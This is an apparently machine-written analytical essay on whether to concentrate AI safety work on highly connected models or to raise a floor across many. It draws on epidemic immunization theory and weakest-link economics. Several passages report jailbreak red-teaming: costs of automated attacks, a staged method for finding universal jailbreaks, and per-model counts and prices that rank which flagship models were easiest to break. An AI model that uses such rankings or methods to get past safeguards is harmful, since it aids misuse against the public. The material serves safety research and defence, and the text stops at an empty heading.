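# Concentrating or Spreading AI Safety Effort Across Many Models

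## The choice and what it depends on

An AI model still needs safety work after training. Testers attack it to find flaws, and others fix those flaws and monitor how the model is used. Few people can do this work, while Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, counted 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public model library. Anyone who funds safety work therefore has to choose between concentrating on a few widely used models and spreading the effort across many obscure ones.

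A team of testers with a one-year budget might have to choose between one model used by hundreds of millions of people and several thousand small models, most of them altered copies of a few well-known ones, with perhaps a few hundred users each. The team could work on the large model all year and still be finding flaws in December, or it could give each small model an hour or two, enough to catch the crudest failures. Time can be as scarce as money. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some of the testers it interviewed were getting days instead of weeks to study a new model before its release, and that testers often had to share a single connection with a usage cap.

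### How a model reaches its users

A developer trains a base model, which others can adapt, and usually trains it further to refuse harmful requests. Safeguards are measures meant to stop harmful output, such as this refusal training, filters and monitoring. The developer then decides how to release the model. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and users reach it through a website, an app or an API (a connection for other software). The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the trained numbers that determine what the model does, and anyone can download, run and alter them.

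Open weights are the start of a chain. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* distinguishes four kinds of derivative, or model made from another:

- a fine-tune, which someone has trained further on new data
- an adapter, a small add-on that changes how the original behaves
- a merge, which combines the weights of two or more models
- a quantized version, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory

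IBM's Granite 3.1 is a modest example. Laufer and colleagues found 146 derivatives of it. IBM's release is a root model, meaning it derives from no other, and it had eighteen direct children (five fine-tunes and thirteen quantized versions). Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had children of their own, yet the family reached five generations. Across Hugging Face, a parent's model card (the page that describes a model, its uses and its risks) is on average about twice as long as its child's, so a tester examining a distant descendant has less information to work from.

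Many people cannot run a large model until someone repackages it, usually by compressing it, into a format that runs on ordinary hardware, such as the common GGUF format. *EvoCache* (2026), a paper on delivering models to web browsers, examined the 1,000 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Of the 100 most-downloaded language models, 61 were available from at least two independent publishers. When different publishers offered the same model at the same compression setting, they had no identical files in 98% of cases. A safety team therefore cannot find every copy of a flawed model by searching for one file. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study of models without working safeguards, treats repackaging as the step that turns a model from "published" into "deployable". If a platform removes the original, the repackaged copies stay up under other accounts.

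The last step is serving, which means running the model for its users. The developer, a cloud company or a hobbyist with a laptop may do this. Miriam Vogel, who heads EqualAI, told Axios that most people encounter AI through companies that deploy it without building it, such as banks, social media platforms and news organisations. All these models, and the developers, platforms and users that link them, make up the model ecosystem.

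### What a provider can take back

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company began to withdraw the update on 28 April and returned users to an earlier version. Users did not have to install anything.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company. People download it more than three million times a month, and OpenAI cannot recall any of the copies. OpenAI can publish a better version, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an update works only if downstream developers adopt it. On Hugging Face, a developer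 with a new version can put a banner on the older model's page, but this doesn't change the copies people already have.

Providers of hosted models can also update the filters, revoke a customer's access, monitor patterns of use and shut the system down, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). But anyone who holds a model's weights can switch off an external filter.

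The two kinds of model are less distinct in practice. A cloud company that serves an open-weight model can add a filter or switch to a newer version for all its customers, so a model that most people use through a few such companies can be partly fixed centrally. Conversely, some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, and Tse and colleagues note that this can override its safeguards.

### Three kinds of work and what they cost

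Red-teaming means testing a model by attacking it to find its flaws. Much of it is a search for jailbreaks, inputs that get past a model's safeguards. Red-teaming by hand takes a lot of time. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts against one safeguard system. Materials can also cost money. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder test of hacking ability would require unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

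Automated attacks are far cheaper, and testers can often reuse them. *AutoRISE* (2026) describes a system that developed its attacks for $116 and then tried them on each further model for $1 to $3. Not all red-teaming is this cheap. If it were, testers would hardly need to choose between one model and a thousand. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) reports that automated attackers trained by reinforcement learning often work poorly on other models, and that training one can take 10,000 queries and more than $100 for a model such as GPT-5. A cheap test can also miss a model's particular weakness if it wasn't designed to find it.

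Agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, cost more to test. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), one project spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine sets of tasks once, and running them eight times for reliability would cost roughly $320,000. Those tasks measure ability, not safety, but a safety test of an agent requires similarly long tasks, so its cost should be similar. Testers also rarely publish detailed results, so a laboratory, a university group and an auditor may each pay for the same runs.

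Access also differs. Anyone can red-team an open-weight model and examine its internal workings. Outsiders who want to study a hosted model before release need the provider's consent, and Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, told Axios that testers "have to stay on their good side". But testers of an open-weight model must also consider what it will do after someone alters it, and each trial alteration takes computing power. Casper and colleagues list evaluating thousands of models at scale among the field's unsolved technical problems.

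A patch is a change to a model or its surrounding system that removes a known flaw. Patching involves making the repair and delivering it. For a hosted model, the provider does both, and delivery takes little work. For an open-weight model, delivery may be the larger part of the work, because every maker of a fine-tune has to repeat the training on the repaired base model, every repackager has to convert the result, and every user has to download it. The repaired weights can't be used in an unrelated model, but the training examples and repair method may be reusable. Patches also require more testing. Tse and colleagues advise developers to re-test the affected parts after any material change to training data, post-training methods, architecture, tools or mode of release.

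The running cost of monitoring a model rises with its traffic. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calculates the cost of a monitor that is itself a language model by multiplying the tokens (fragments of words) it reads by one rate and the tokens it writes by another, then adding the two. The cost also depends heavily on the monitor's design. Anthropic's first set of classifiers, programs that detect harmful exchanges, added 23.7% to its computing costs. The later version adds about 1%, because a very cheap check screens everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one. Other forms of monitoring are still costly. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, reports that OpenAI checks all of its Astra model's tool-using work outside the company for misaligned behaviour, and that OpenAI itself describes the computing cost as significant.

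Only whoever runs a model can monitor it in this way, so nobody monitors a model on a private laptop unless its owner wants that. Whether a monitor can be reused on another model depends on how closely it is tied to the original model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared classifiers that guarded two different Claude models. They expected the difference in models to matter little because the system's robustness depends mainly on the strength of the classifier. That suggests a separate classifier can be moved from one model to another. The first check in their system, which takes little compute, is harder to move because it is a probe that reads the model's internal states, and these differ between models.

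### The allocation problem

The team's choice is a problem of dividing a budget. Little published work puts it this way for AI models, but the general form is standard. Let xᵢ be the effort that goes to model i, and B the total budget. The team chooses the xᵢ so as to

minimise Σᵢ Eᵢ × Sᵢ × pᵢ(xᵢ), with Σᵢ xᵢ ≤ B and every xᵢ ≥ 0.

Eᵢ is exposure, the number of occasions over a period such as a month on which model i could do harm. For deliberate misuse, this is the number of harmful requests the model receives. Sᵢ is severity, the average damage when the safeguards fail on such an occasion. pᵢ(xᵢ) is the chance that they fail, which should decrease as the effort xᵢ increases. Multiplying the three gives the expected harm from one model, and adding up these products gives the expected harm from all of them.

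Suppose, as an invented example, that a large model receives a million harmful requests a month and answers 2% of them. Another week of safety work would cut that to 1.9%, preventing 1,000 harmful answers a month. A small derivative receives 500 harmful requests a month and answers 60% of them. A week's work there would cut that to 20%, preventing 200 harmful answers a month. If the harmful answers are equally severe, the week is better spent on the large model, even though its safeguards are already much better. The derivative becomes the better choice if nine others share its flaw and one week's work repairs all ten, because that would prevent 2,000 harmful answers a month. It is also the better choice if each of its harmful answers does ten times as much damage as one from the large model.

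Tse and colleagues weigh similar factors when deciding whether an open-weight release is too risky: where the model is deployed, who might cause harm with it, what it can do, and how well society can absorb the damage. The first two mostly affect exposure, and the last two severity. They recommend an overall judgement instead of a calculation, which is reasonable when nobody can measure the factors well. They also argue that an assessment of open weights should start from what a well-resourced actor could get the model to do by fine-tuning it. By that standard, a model that looks harmless on release may still have a high Sᵢ.

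Exposure looks like the easy term, since everyone seems to know which models are the most deployed. But "most deployed" has at least five meanings:

- Users: how many people use the model in a given period. Providers of hosted models know this. It gives the same weight to someone who asks one question a month and someone who works with the model all day.
- Downloads, which apply only to open weights. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the platform counts server requests for certain files, and it does not remove repeats by the same user. An automated system that fetches a model every night adds to the count each time.
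- Tokens served: how much text the model processes. This probably comes closest to the number of occasions for harm, but it leaves out whatever people run privately.
- Derivatives: how many other models descend from it. A model with few direct users can score highly here.
- Applications: how many products use the model underneath. A single banking app may stand for millions of customers who have no idea which model answers them.

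These rankings can differ completely. In Laufer and colleagues' snapshot, the most-downloaded model on Hugging Face was a detector of explicit images, while FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, had the most direct derivatives. A team that wants to protect "the most deployed model" has to decide first what that means, and the right definition depends on how the team expects harm to arise.

There are three main positions on where AI safety effort should go. One is to protect the most connected models first, because so many users and derivative models depend on them. Another is to bring every model up to a minimum standard, so that no easy target remains. The third is to protect the models and uses that could do the worst damage, however few people are involved.

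The choice between concentrating and spreading effort depends on five facts. The most basic is how concentrated use is, since that determines how unequal the Eᵢ are. The next three concern links between models, which the formula leaves out. Protection may pass from a base model to its derivatives, in which case work on one model lowers the failure rate of many. Misusers may switch to a less protected model when refused (displacement), in which case effort on one model raises exposure on another. Harm may also spread from one AI system to the next, in which case a single failure causes others and the simple sum is too low.

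The fifth fact is how much harm each further unit of effort prevents. Under diminishing returns, each extra hour on a model prevents less harm than the hour before, so at some point the team does better to move on to the next model. Under threshold returns, effort on a model prevents little harm until it reaches a minimum amount, so spending an hour or two on each of several thousand models might achieve almost nothing.

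## The case for protecting the most connected models first

If most models derive from a few base models, a safety team that repairs one of those few may also improve hundreds of models it never examines. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, has 146 derivatives. If only a tenth of them kept a safeguard that IBM added to the original, it would still protect about fifteen models besides Granite itself. Adding the same safeguard to a derivative with no descendants would protect only that model. Concentrating effort on base models also has a practical advantage, because a safety team can negotiate one by one with the developers of twenty major base models but not with the makers of 1.86 million models.

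So far the argument depends on inheritance. It becomes stronger if harm can also pass from one AI system to another, which is far from settled. Protecting a well-connected system would then also shield its neighbours, because harm could no longer reach them through it. *Statistical physics of vaccination* (Wang, Bauch and colleagues, 2016) explains that epidemiologists call this indirect protection herd immunity. Physicists have calculated how much herd immunity a given number of doses produces on networks of different shapes, and their results are the main theoretical support for protecting the most connected models first. Their calculations were meant for diseases and computer viruses, so applying them to AI models is an analogy.

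### The epidemic threshold

In *Immunization of complex networks* (2002), Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani worked out how many members of a network must be immune before an infection dies out. They used the susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model, in which every node, which may stand for a person or a computer, is either infected or susceptible, meaning healthy but able to catch the infection. An infected node passes the infection along each of its links at rate ν and recovers at rate δ, after which it can catch the infection again. The outcome depends on the spreading rate, λ = ν/δ. At λ = 0.25, an infected node recovers four times as fast as it infects any one healthy neighbour.

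Suppose first that every node has about the same degree, or number of links. Let ⟨k⟩ be the average degree and ρ the infected share of the nodes. If the unit of time is the average recovery time, the infected share changes as

dρ/dt = −ρ + λ⟨k⟩ρ(1 − ρ).

The first term represents recoveries and the second represents new infections. Each infected node has ⟨k⟩ links, and a fraction 1 − ρ of them lead to healthy nodes. While the infection is rare, 1 − ρ is close to 1 and the right-hand side is roughly (λ⟨k⟩ − 1)ρ. The infection therefore grows if λ is above 1/⟨k⟩, the epidemic threshold λc, and dies out if λ is below it. With six links per node, the threshold is about 0.17.

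Many real networks are much less even, and they need a separate equation for each degree. Let P(k) be the share of nodes that have k links, and ρₖ the infected share of those nodes. Then

dρₖ/dt = −ρₖ + λk(1 − ρₖ)Θ,

where Θ is the chance that a randomly chosen link leads to an infected node. A node with twice as many links is twice as likely to be at the end of one, so each degree counts in proportion to k:

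Θ = Σₖ kP(k)ρₖ / ⟨k⟩.

If the infection settles at a steady level, dρₖ/dt is zero and ρₖ = λkΘ/(1 + λkΘ). Just above the threshold Θ is tiny, so the denominator is nearly 1 and ρₖ ≈ λkΘ. Substituting this into the formula for Θ gives

Θ ≈ λΘ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩,

where ⟨k²⟩ is the average of the squared degrees. Dividing both sides by Θ leaves 1 = λ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩, so the threshold is

λc = ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩.

Degree is squared because it affects both a node's chance of catching the infection and the number of neighbours it can infect. While the infection is rare, a node with 100 links is fifty times as likely to catch it as a node with two, and can then pass it to fifty times as many neighbours. A few nodes with very many links, called hubs, can therefore greatly lower the threshold.

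### Random immunization

The simplest policy is random immunization, which makes a fraction g of the nodes immune without regard to their links. Only a fraction 1 − g of contacts now lead to nodes that can catch the infection, so the effective spreading rate falls to λ(1 − g). The infection dies out when this reaches the threshold. The critical fraction gc therefore satisfies

1 − gc = ⟨k⟩/(λ⟨k²⟩).

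If degrees become more unequal while their average stays the same, ⟨k²⟩ grows, so the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and gc approaches 1. Random immunization then has to cover almost every node.

The extreme case is a scale-free network, in which the share of nodes with k links is proportional to k to the power −γ. When γ is between 2 and 3, ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit as the network grows. The effect is also large in finite networks. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, considered networks with γ near 2.5 in which few nodes have more than 100 to 1,000 links, and found a threshold about a tenth of that for an even network with the same average number of links.

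Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani also simulated infections on two kinds of network, with 10,000 to 1,000,000 nodes and an average of six links per node. In one kind, nodes had similar numbers of links. The other was built by adding nodes one at a time and linking each mostly to nodes that already had many links, which produced hubs. The simulations started with half of the non-immune nodes infected and λ set at 0.25. On the even network, the infection died out once about 38.5% of the nodes were immune, close to the 36% that the formula predicts. On the network with hubs, they found no such threshold. The infection became rarer as more nodes were immunized at random, but it persisted in a large enough network.

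Computer viruses of the 1990s seem to have behaved in the same way. Antivirus software usually appeared within days or weeks of the first report of a virus. Yet from 1996 to 2000, viruses lasted an average of six to fourteen months, depending on their type, even though they typically infected no more than about one computer in a thousand. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani regard antivirus software as random immunization, because coverage depended on which users happened to scan their files and install updates. The long lifetimes are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it.

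### Targeted immunization

Targeted immunization protects the nodes with the highest degree first. In the same simulations, it ended the infection on the uneven network once about 16% of nodes were immunized. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani also derived an approximate formula for the coverage needed on this kind of network, gc ≈ exp(−2/(mλ)), where m is the smallest degree. With their settings (m = 3 and λ = 0.25), the formula gives 7%, which is too low here, but even 16% is far below what random immunization requires.

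On the even network, immunizing the most connected nodes did no better than immunizing nodes at random, because the most connected nodes had only slightly more links than the rest.

They repeated the comparison on a map of part of the real Internet, with 6,313 nodes and an average of about four links per node. Immunizing a random quarter of the nodes reduced the infection by less than half. Targeting the most connected nodes ended the infection when only a very small share of nodes was immunized.

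Targeting raises the threshold in two ways: it takes the largest degrees out of the averages, and it cuts links that the remaining nodes had to the hubs. Let p be the share of all link ends that belong to immune nodes. Each link of a remaining node then survives with probability 1 − p, and the new threshold follows from

1/λc = (⟨k²⟩ₜ/⟨k⟩ₜ)(1 − p) + p,

where the subscript t restricts the averages to nodes that are not immune.

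### A network of 1,000 nodes

An invented network of 1,000 nodes shows the size of the difference. In it, 990 nodes have two links each, 10 have 100 links each, and the infection has λ = 0.25.

⟨k⟩ = (990 × 2 + 10 × 100)/1,000 = 2.98

⟨k²⟩ = (990 × 2² + 10 × 100²)/1,000 = 103.96

λc = 2.98/103.96 ≈ 0.029

The spreading rate is almost nine times the threshold, so the infection persists. For random immunization,

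1 − gc = 2.98/(0.25 × 103.96) ≈ 0.115,

so gc is about 0.885, and about 885 of the 1,000 nodes must be immune.

The ten hubs hold 1,000 of the 2,980 link ends, so immunizing only them gives p ≈ 0.336. Every remaining node started with two links, so ⟨k²⟩ₜ/⟨k⟩ₜ = 4/2 = 2.

1/λc = 2 × 0.664 + 0.336 ≈ 1.664

λc ≈ 0.60

The threshold is now well above 0.25, and the infection dies out. Ten doses have done the work of 885.

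The hubs make the network vulnerable as well as easy to protect. If all 1,000 nodes had about 2.98 links each, the threshold would be 1/2.98, or about 0.34, and this infection would die out without any immunization. Targeting would hardly help against a more contagious infection, because any ten nodes would hold 1% of the link ends instead of 34%.

Protecting nine hubs is not enough, however. With one hub left unprotected, the same formula gives a threshold of about 0.20, still below 0.25, so the infection survives, though it is much weaker than before. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani reach a similar answer using a different method. They show that immunizing at least 1 − 1/(λk) of the nodes at each degree k is enough to end an infection. Here that means 96% of the hubs and none of the small nodes. If AI models worked like this, agreements with nine of the ten leading developers might not stop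 a spreading harm.

These figures are mean-field approximations. They account for how many links each node has but not which nodes it links to, as if the network constantly reshuffled its links. In this example, the approximation assumes that a third of a hub's 100 links lead to the other nine hubs, which is impossible if two nodes share at most one link. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2010), in *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks*, studied networks with fixed links and found that a hub and its neighbours can keep an SIS infection going by reinfecting one another whenever λ is above 1/√k_max, where k_max is the hub's degree. For a hub with 100 links, this threshold is 0.1. It is higher than the mean-field value of 0.029 but lower than the example's λ of 0.25, so the infection still persists in the unprotected network.

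The result for ten immune hubs is also reliable. *Epidemic processes in complex networks*, a review of the field, gives a rigorous result that the SIS threshold is at least one divided by the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, the table of which nodes are linked. This eigenvalue can't exceed the highest degree in the network. Once the hubs are immune, the highest degree is two, so the threshold is at least 0.5. The mean-field formula is also reasonably accurate for very uneven networks in general. *An overview of epidemic models with phase transitions to absorbing states* (2020) reports a consensus that it is accurate for scale-free networks with γ below 2.5.

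### Finding the hubs without a map

Targeting requires knowing every node's degree, and often nobody does. *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations* (Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham, 2003) proposed a way around this called acquaintance immunization. A health worker picks people at random, asks each for the name of one random contact, and immunizes that contact instead. Well-connected people are contacts of many others, so they are named often. In the 1,000-node network, a randomly picked node has a 1% chance of being a hub, while a random contact of that node has about a 34% chance.

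On scale-free networks with exponents between 2 and 3, the calculated coverage needed to stop even an infection that passes along every link is nearly 100% for random immunization and about 25% for acquaintance immunization. For an exponent of 2.5, acquaintance immunization requires about 81 enquiries per 100 nodes, many of which lead to the same hubs. Immunizing only contacts whom at least two people name lowers the required coverage further. Acquaintance immunization also helped when the number of links per node followed a bell curve centred on three. That distribution is narrower, but some nodes still have twice as many links as others.

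*Immunization of Real Complex Communication Networks*, by Gómez-Gardeñes, Echenique and Moreno, compares immunization strategies on two real maps of the Internet. Targeting worked best, random immunization worst, and acquaintance immunization somewhere between. The paper's own method, which looks a few steps around each node and immunizes the best-connected node there, came closer to targeting. *Improving immunization strategies*, by Gallos, Liljeros and colleagues (2007), also describes a method that uses only local information and is practically as efficient as full targeting. Not knowing the whole network is therefore a much weaker objection to targeting than it first appears.

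On a public model library, a safety team could do something similar by picking models at random and looking up what each was made from. Popular base models would soon come up repeatedly. The procedure doesn't work where the link is secret, such as when a bank doesn't disclose which model runs its app.

### Better rankings than degree

Counting links is a crude way to choose what to protect. Hubs often link to one another, so after the first few are immune the next may add little. Morone and Makse (2015), in *Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation*, proposed a measure that also takes account of a node's surroundings. They call it collective influence:

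CI(i) = (kᵢ − 1) × Σⱼ (kⱼ − 1),

where the sum covers all nodes j that are exactly ℓ steps from node i, and the analyst chooses ℓ. Their algorithm removes the node with the highest score, reduces its neighbours' degrees by one, recalculates the scores and repeats this until no large connected piece remains.

By this measure, a node with few links can outrank a hub. With ℓ = 1, a node with four links to neighbours of degree 50 scores 3 × 4 × 49 = 588, while a node with twenty links to neighbours of degree two scores 19 × 20 × 1 = 380. Morone and Makse call the first kind "weak-nodes" and found many of them among 469,013 Twitter users. When their method had removed enough users to break up that network, removing the same number by degree or similar rankings still left 30% to 70% of it connected. On a network of 14 million mobile phone users in Mexico, their method needed about 35% fewer immunizations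 than the best of the simpler rankings, a difference of half a million.

A simpler method soon did better. Zdeborová, Zhang and Zhou (2016) pointed out in *Fast and simple decycling and dismantling of networks* that some hubs lead mostly to dead ends. Their algorithm, CoreHD, repeatedly strips away nodes with a single link and then removes the node with the highest degree in what is left. To break a random network of 50,000 nodes into small pieces, CoreHD had to remove 18.5% of them, compared with 20.1% for collective influence, 22.3% for degree and a theoretical minimum of about 17.5%. CoreHD's lead over collective influence was far larger on an email network of 265,214 nodes, where it removed 1,070 nodes and collective influence removed 21,465.

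*NetBreaker* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 methods on 185 networks by the share of nodes each method had to remove before the largest connected piece held no more than a tenth of the network.

| Method | Median share of nodes to remove |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 77.3% |
| Degree, ranked once | 20.0% |
| Degree, updated after each removal | 16.1% |
| Collective influence | 13.7% |
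| CoreHD | 10.7% |

Most of the gain comes from replacing random choice with a simple count of links. The better methods roughly halve what remains. Machine-learning methods did not consistently beat the strongest older ones. If this carries over to AI models, a safety team could get most of the benefit from a rough list of the best-connected models. A more refined ranking would matter mainly when the team could protect very few models.

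These comparisons measure how quickly a network breaks into disconnected pieces, which is not quite the same as how many nodes an infection reaches. Also, a node from which infections spread widely isn't always a good one to immunize. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* gives the example of nodes in a network's dense core. An outbreak that starts at one of these nodes reaches many others, but immunizing that node has little effect because the infection has other paths through the core.

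### What the argument assumes about AI models

These results apply only if harm can pass from one AI system to another. Without contagion, a widely used base model still matters because of its users and derivatives, but there is no epidemic threshold to raise, and the benefit of protecting it is just the sum of the harm prevented in each model.

The type of link also matters. In the SIS model, an infection can travel both ways along a link. A flaw in a base model may pass down to a fine-tune, but a flaw that arises in the fine-tune can't pass back up to its parent. Collective influence would give a high score to a merge of four popular models, yet protecting the merge wouldn't protect the four originals. Agents that exchange messages can affect one another, but the model with the most derivatives isn't necessarily the one behind the most agents. A team would need to know which network the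 harm travels on before it could identify the hubs.

A hub is so dangerous in the SIS model partly because its neighbours can reinfect it repeatedly. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras found that hubs play a much smaller part when each node can catch the infection only once. An AI model that falls to a new jailbreak soon after each patch resembles a node that keeps being reinfected, while a flaw that a developer can remove for good is more like an infection that a node can catch only once.

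The calculations also assume perfect immunity, but Wang and colleagues cite failure rates of 2% to 50% for licensed vaccines, even in the favourable conditions of clinical trials. Safeguards on AI models are imperfect too. If protection in the 1,000-node network blocks only 90% of the infections that would otherwise reach each hub, the hubs' contribution to ⟨k²⟩ falls from 100 to 10, and the threshold becomes 2.98/(3.96 + 10), or about 0.21. The infection then survives even though all ten hubs have protection. A node that can't fall ill may still pass the infection on. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues compare this to a computer whose antivirus software protects its owner but doesn't stop the virus from reaching others. Similarly, a base model that refuses harmful requests might have derivatives that comply with them.

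Another assumption is that the network stays the same while safeguards are added. During an epidemic, people often avoid contact with others, which changes the network through which the disease spreads. Developers could likewise switch to a different base model if safeguards made the first one less useful, and misusers might switch too. The models a safety team had chosen to protect would then no longer be the most connected ones.

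Finally, the theory treats all infections as equally bad and all immunizations as equal in effort. Neither is likely to be true of AI models, which differ enormously in capability and may take anywhere from an hour to many months to test. In the 1,000-node network, targeting takes less total effort than random coverage unless a hub is more than about 760 times as much work to protect as a small node. Random coverage of 885 nodes includes about nine hubs and 876 small nodes, and targeting replaces those 876 with roughly one more hub. The margin is so wide because the hubs have fifty times as many links as the other nodes, and it would be narrower in a network whose links were spread more evenly.

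## The case for raising the floor across many models

Protecting the most connected models works if harm travels along the links between them. A person who wants help with an attack doesn't need those links, because they can try another model if one refuses. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, makes this argument in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It describes a race in which the person gives up, does enough to be noticed by security staff, or finds a model that complies. The risk then depends mainly on the least protected model that is capable enough to help, and extra work on a well-protected one achieves little. On this view, safety teams should bring every capable model up to a minimum standard, or floor.

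### Sum, minimum and maximum

Whether this is right depends on how separate efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had traditionally added up everyone's contributions to a shared good, and described two other possibilities. If xᵢ is the effort of member i and X is the protection that the whole group gets, the three cases are:

- Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
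- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- Best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian (2004) applied these three cases to computer systems and illustrated them with city walls. A wall's strength may depend on the combined work of its builders. If attackers can climb over at the lowest point, only the height of that point matters. If the city has several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters.

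Total accidental harm to ordinary users is roughly the sum of the harm each model does to its own users. When a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice, the quality of other chatbots makes no difference to that person. A model with more users therefore deserves more attention.

For deliberate misuse, overall safety is closer to the minimum across models, but how close depends on how persistent the misuser is. Suppose that two of four equally capable models will help with an attack, and that a misuser tries them in random order. Someone who tries only one has a 50% chance of getting help. Trying two raises the chance to 83%, and trying three guarantees help. Economists call such intermediate cases "weaker link" cases. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, treats Hirshleifer's weakest link as the extreme form of this broader class.

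The best-shot case fits the invention of defences better than it fits any kind of harm. If one laboratory publishes a reliable way to detect jailbreaks, every other developer can copy it, however many teams failed to find it. That is a reason to concentrate research even if every model needs the resulting safeguards.

### Why developers may not raise the floor themselves

In Varian's model, each party weighs the cost of its own effort against what it gains if the system stays safe. In the sum case, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others rely on it. In the weakest-link case, the party with the lowest ratio sets the level of effort for everyone, because the others gain nothing by doing more than it does.

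A hypothetical example with two developers illustrates the loss this can cause. Suppose that effort x prevents a disaster with probability 1 − e⁻ˣ and that each unit of effort costs 1. Developer A values prevention at 10, and developer B values it at 2. A developer who values prevention at v adds effort until the next unit is worth no more than it costs, which happens at x = ln v.

| | Effort | Chance of preventing the disaster |
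|---|---|---|
| Sum: A works alone | 2.30 | 90% |
| Weakest link: A matches B | 0.69 each | 50% |
| Weakest link: best for both together | 1.79 each | 83% |

B won't raise its effort to 1.79 on its own, because the extra effort would leave it 0.43 worse off. But A would gain 2.23, so A could profitably pay B to improve, or share its methods with B. By this reasoning, a well-protected laboratory that wants to prevent misuse may do more good by helping a careless competitor than by improving its own safeguards.

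The gap exists because the two developers value prevention differently. If each valued it at 6, both would choose 1.79 without outside pressure. Hirshleifer's more optimistic result concerned this tendency to match one another. He found that people undersupply a shared good less in the weakest-link case than under the sum rule. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found that, as predicted, free riding was lowest in weakest-link games and highest in best-shot games.

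AI developers don't seem to value prevention equally. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, says he reported what his team considered a severe jailbreak to one developer and was told that fixing it was "not on our roadmap", while another developer gave a similar finding top priority.

The number of developers also matters. Varian shows that when costs vary, adding parties makes a system more reliable if reliability depends on the sum of their efforts, and less reliable if it depends on the weakest effort. If each capable model had an independent 10% chance of being badly protected, the chance that at least one was badly protected would be 34% with four models and 88% with twenty.

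Varian's remedy for the weakest-link case is a standard of due care. If the system fails, a party that fell short of the standard pays for the others' losses, while a party that met it owes nothing. In the example, a standard of 1.79 would be enough to make B do its share. Making one party pay for every failure works less well because the others, expecting full compensation, have no reason to make an effort, and the weakest-link case needs effort from everyone.

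### What FAR.AI found

FAR.AI's tests show how uneven protection was across models in mid-2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same 1,500 attacks against four flagship models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. Software assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random from known techniques, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500.

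The team first tried every attack on eight harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Attacks that worked on at least half of a domain's requests went on to a second set of 24, and those that passed again went on to the full set of 72. An attack that worked on at least 75% of the full set counted as a universal jailbreak, meaning that someone could reuse it for most harmful requests in that domain.

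| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert attacks | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The two low prices are averages, calculated by dividing the cost of the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The search found none for the other two models, so their prices are statistical lower bounds. If a universal jailbreak of this kind exists for either of these models, Timm and colleagues are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 in a given domain to find it.

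They also made a more careful estimate for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak. This attacker tests candidates in random order, screens each on eight requests, confirms the promising ones on about a hundred, and stops at the first success. The estimate is the price of one attempt times the expected number of candidates and the attempts spent on each, corrected for near-duplicate jailbreaks. By this measure, Grok 4.5 costs $102 to $206 to break and Gemini 3.1 Pro $307 to $581, except in biology. The ranking stays the same, but the gap between Grok 4.5 and the two strongest models is at least 69-fold to 139-fold, depending on the domain, compared with roughly 240-fold in the headline figures.

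In biology, random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. This conflicts with FAR.AI's announcement, which claims that a $58 attack on Grok 4.5 worked in every domain. Gleave gave Cognitive Revolution two explanations for the stronger protection in biology. The first is that developers started there, and good safeguards take about a year to build. The second is that harmful questions are easier to separate from harmless ones in biology than in chemistry, where much of the sensitive knowledge has ordinary industrial uses. Google and xAI can evidently build strong safeguards for a domain, so their weaker results elsewhere probably reflect priorities as well as difficulty.

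Newer models aren't always safer, either. Grok 4.5 had none of the universal jailbreaks in biology that expert attacks had found in Grok 4.3, but it had as many or more in the other four domains.

### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

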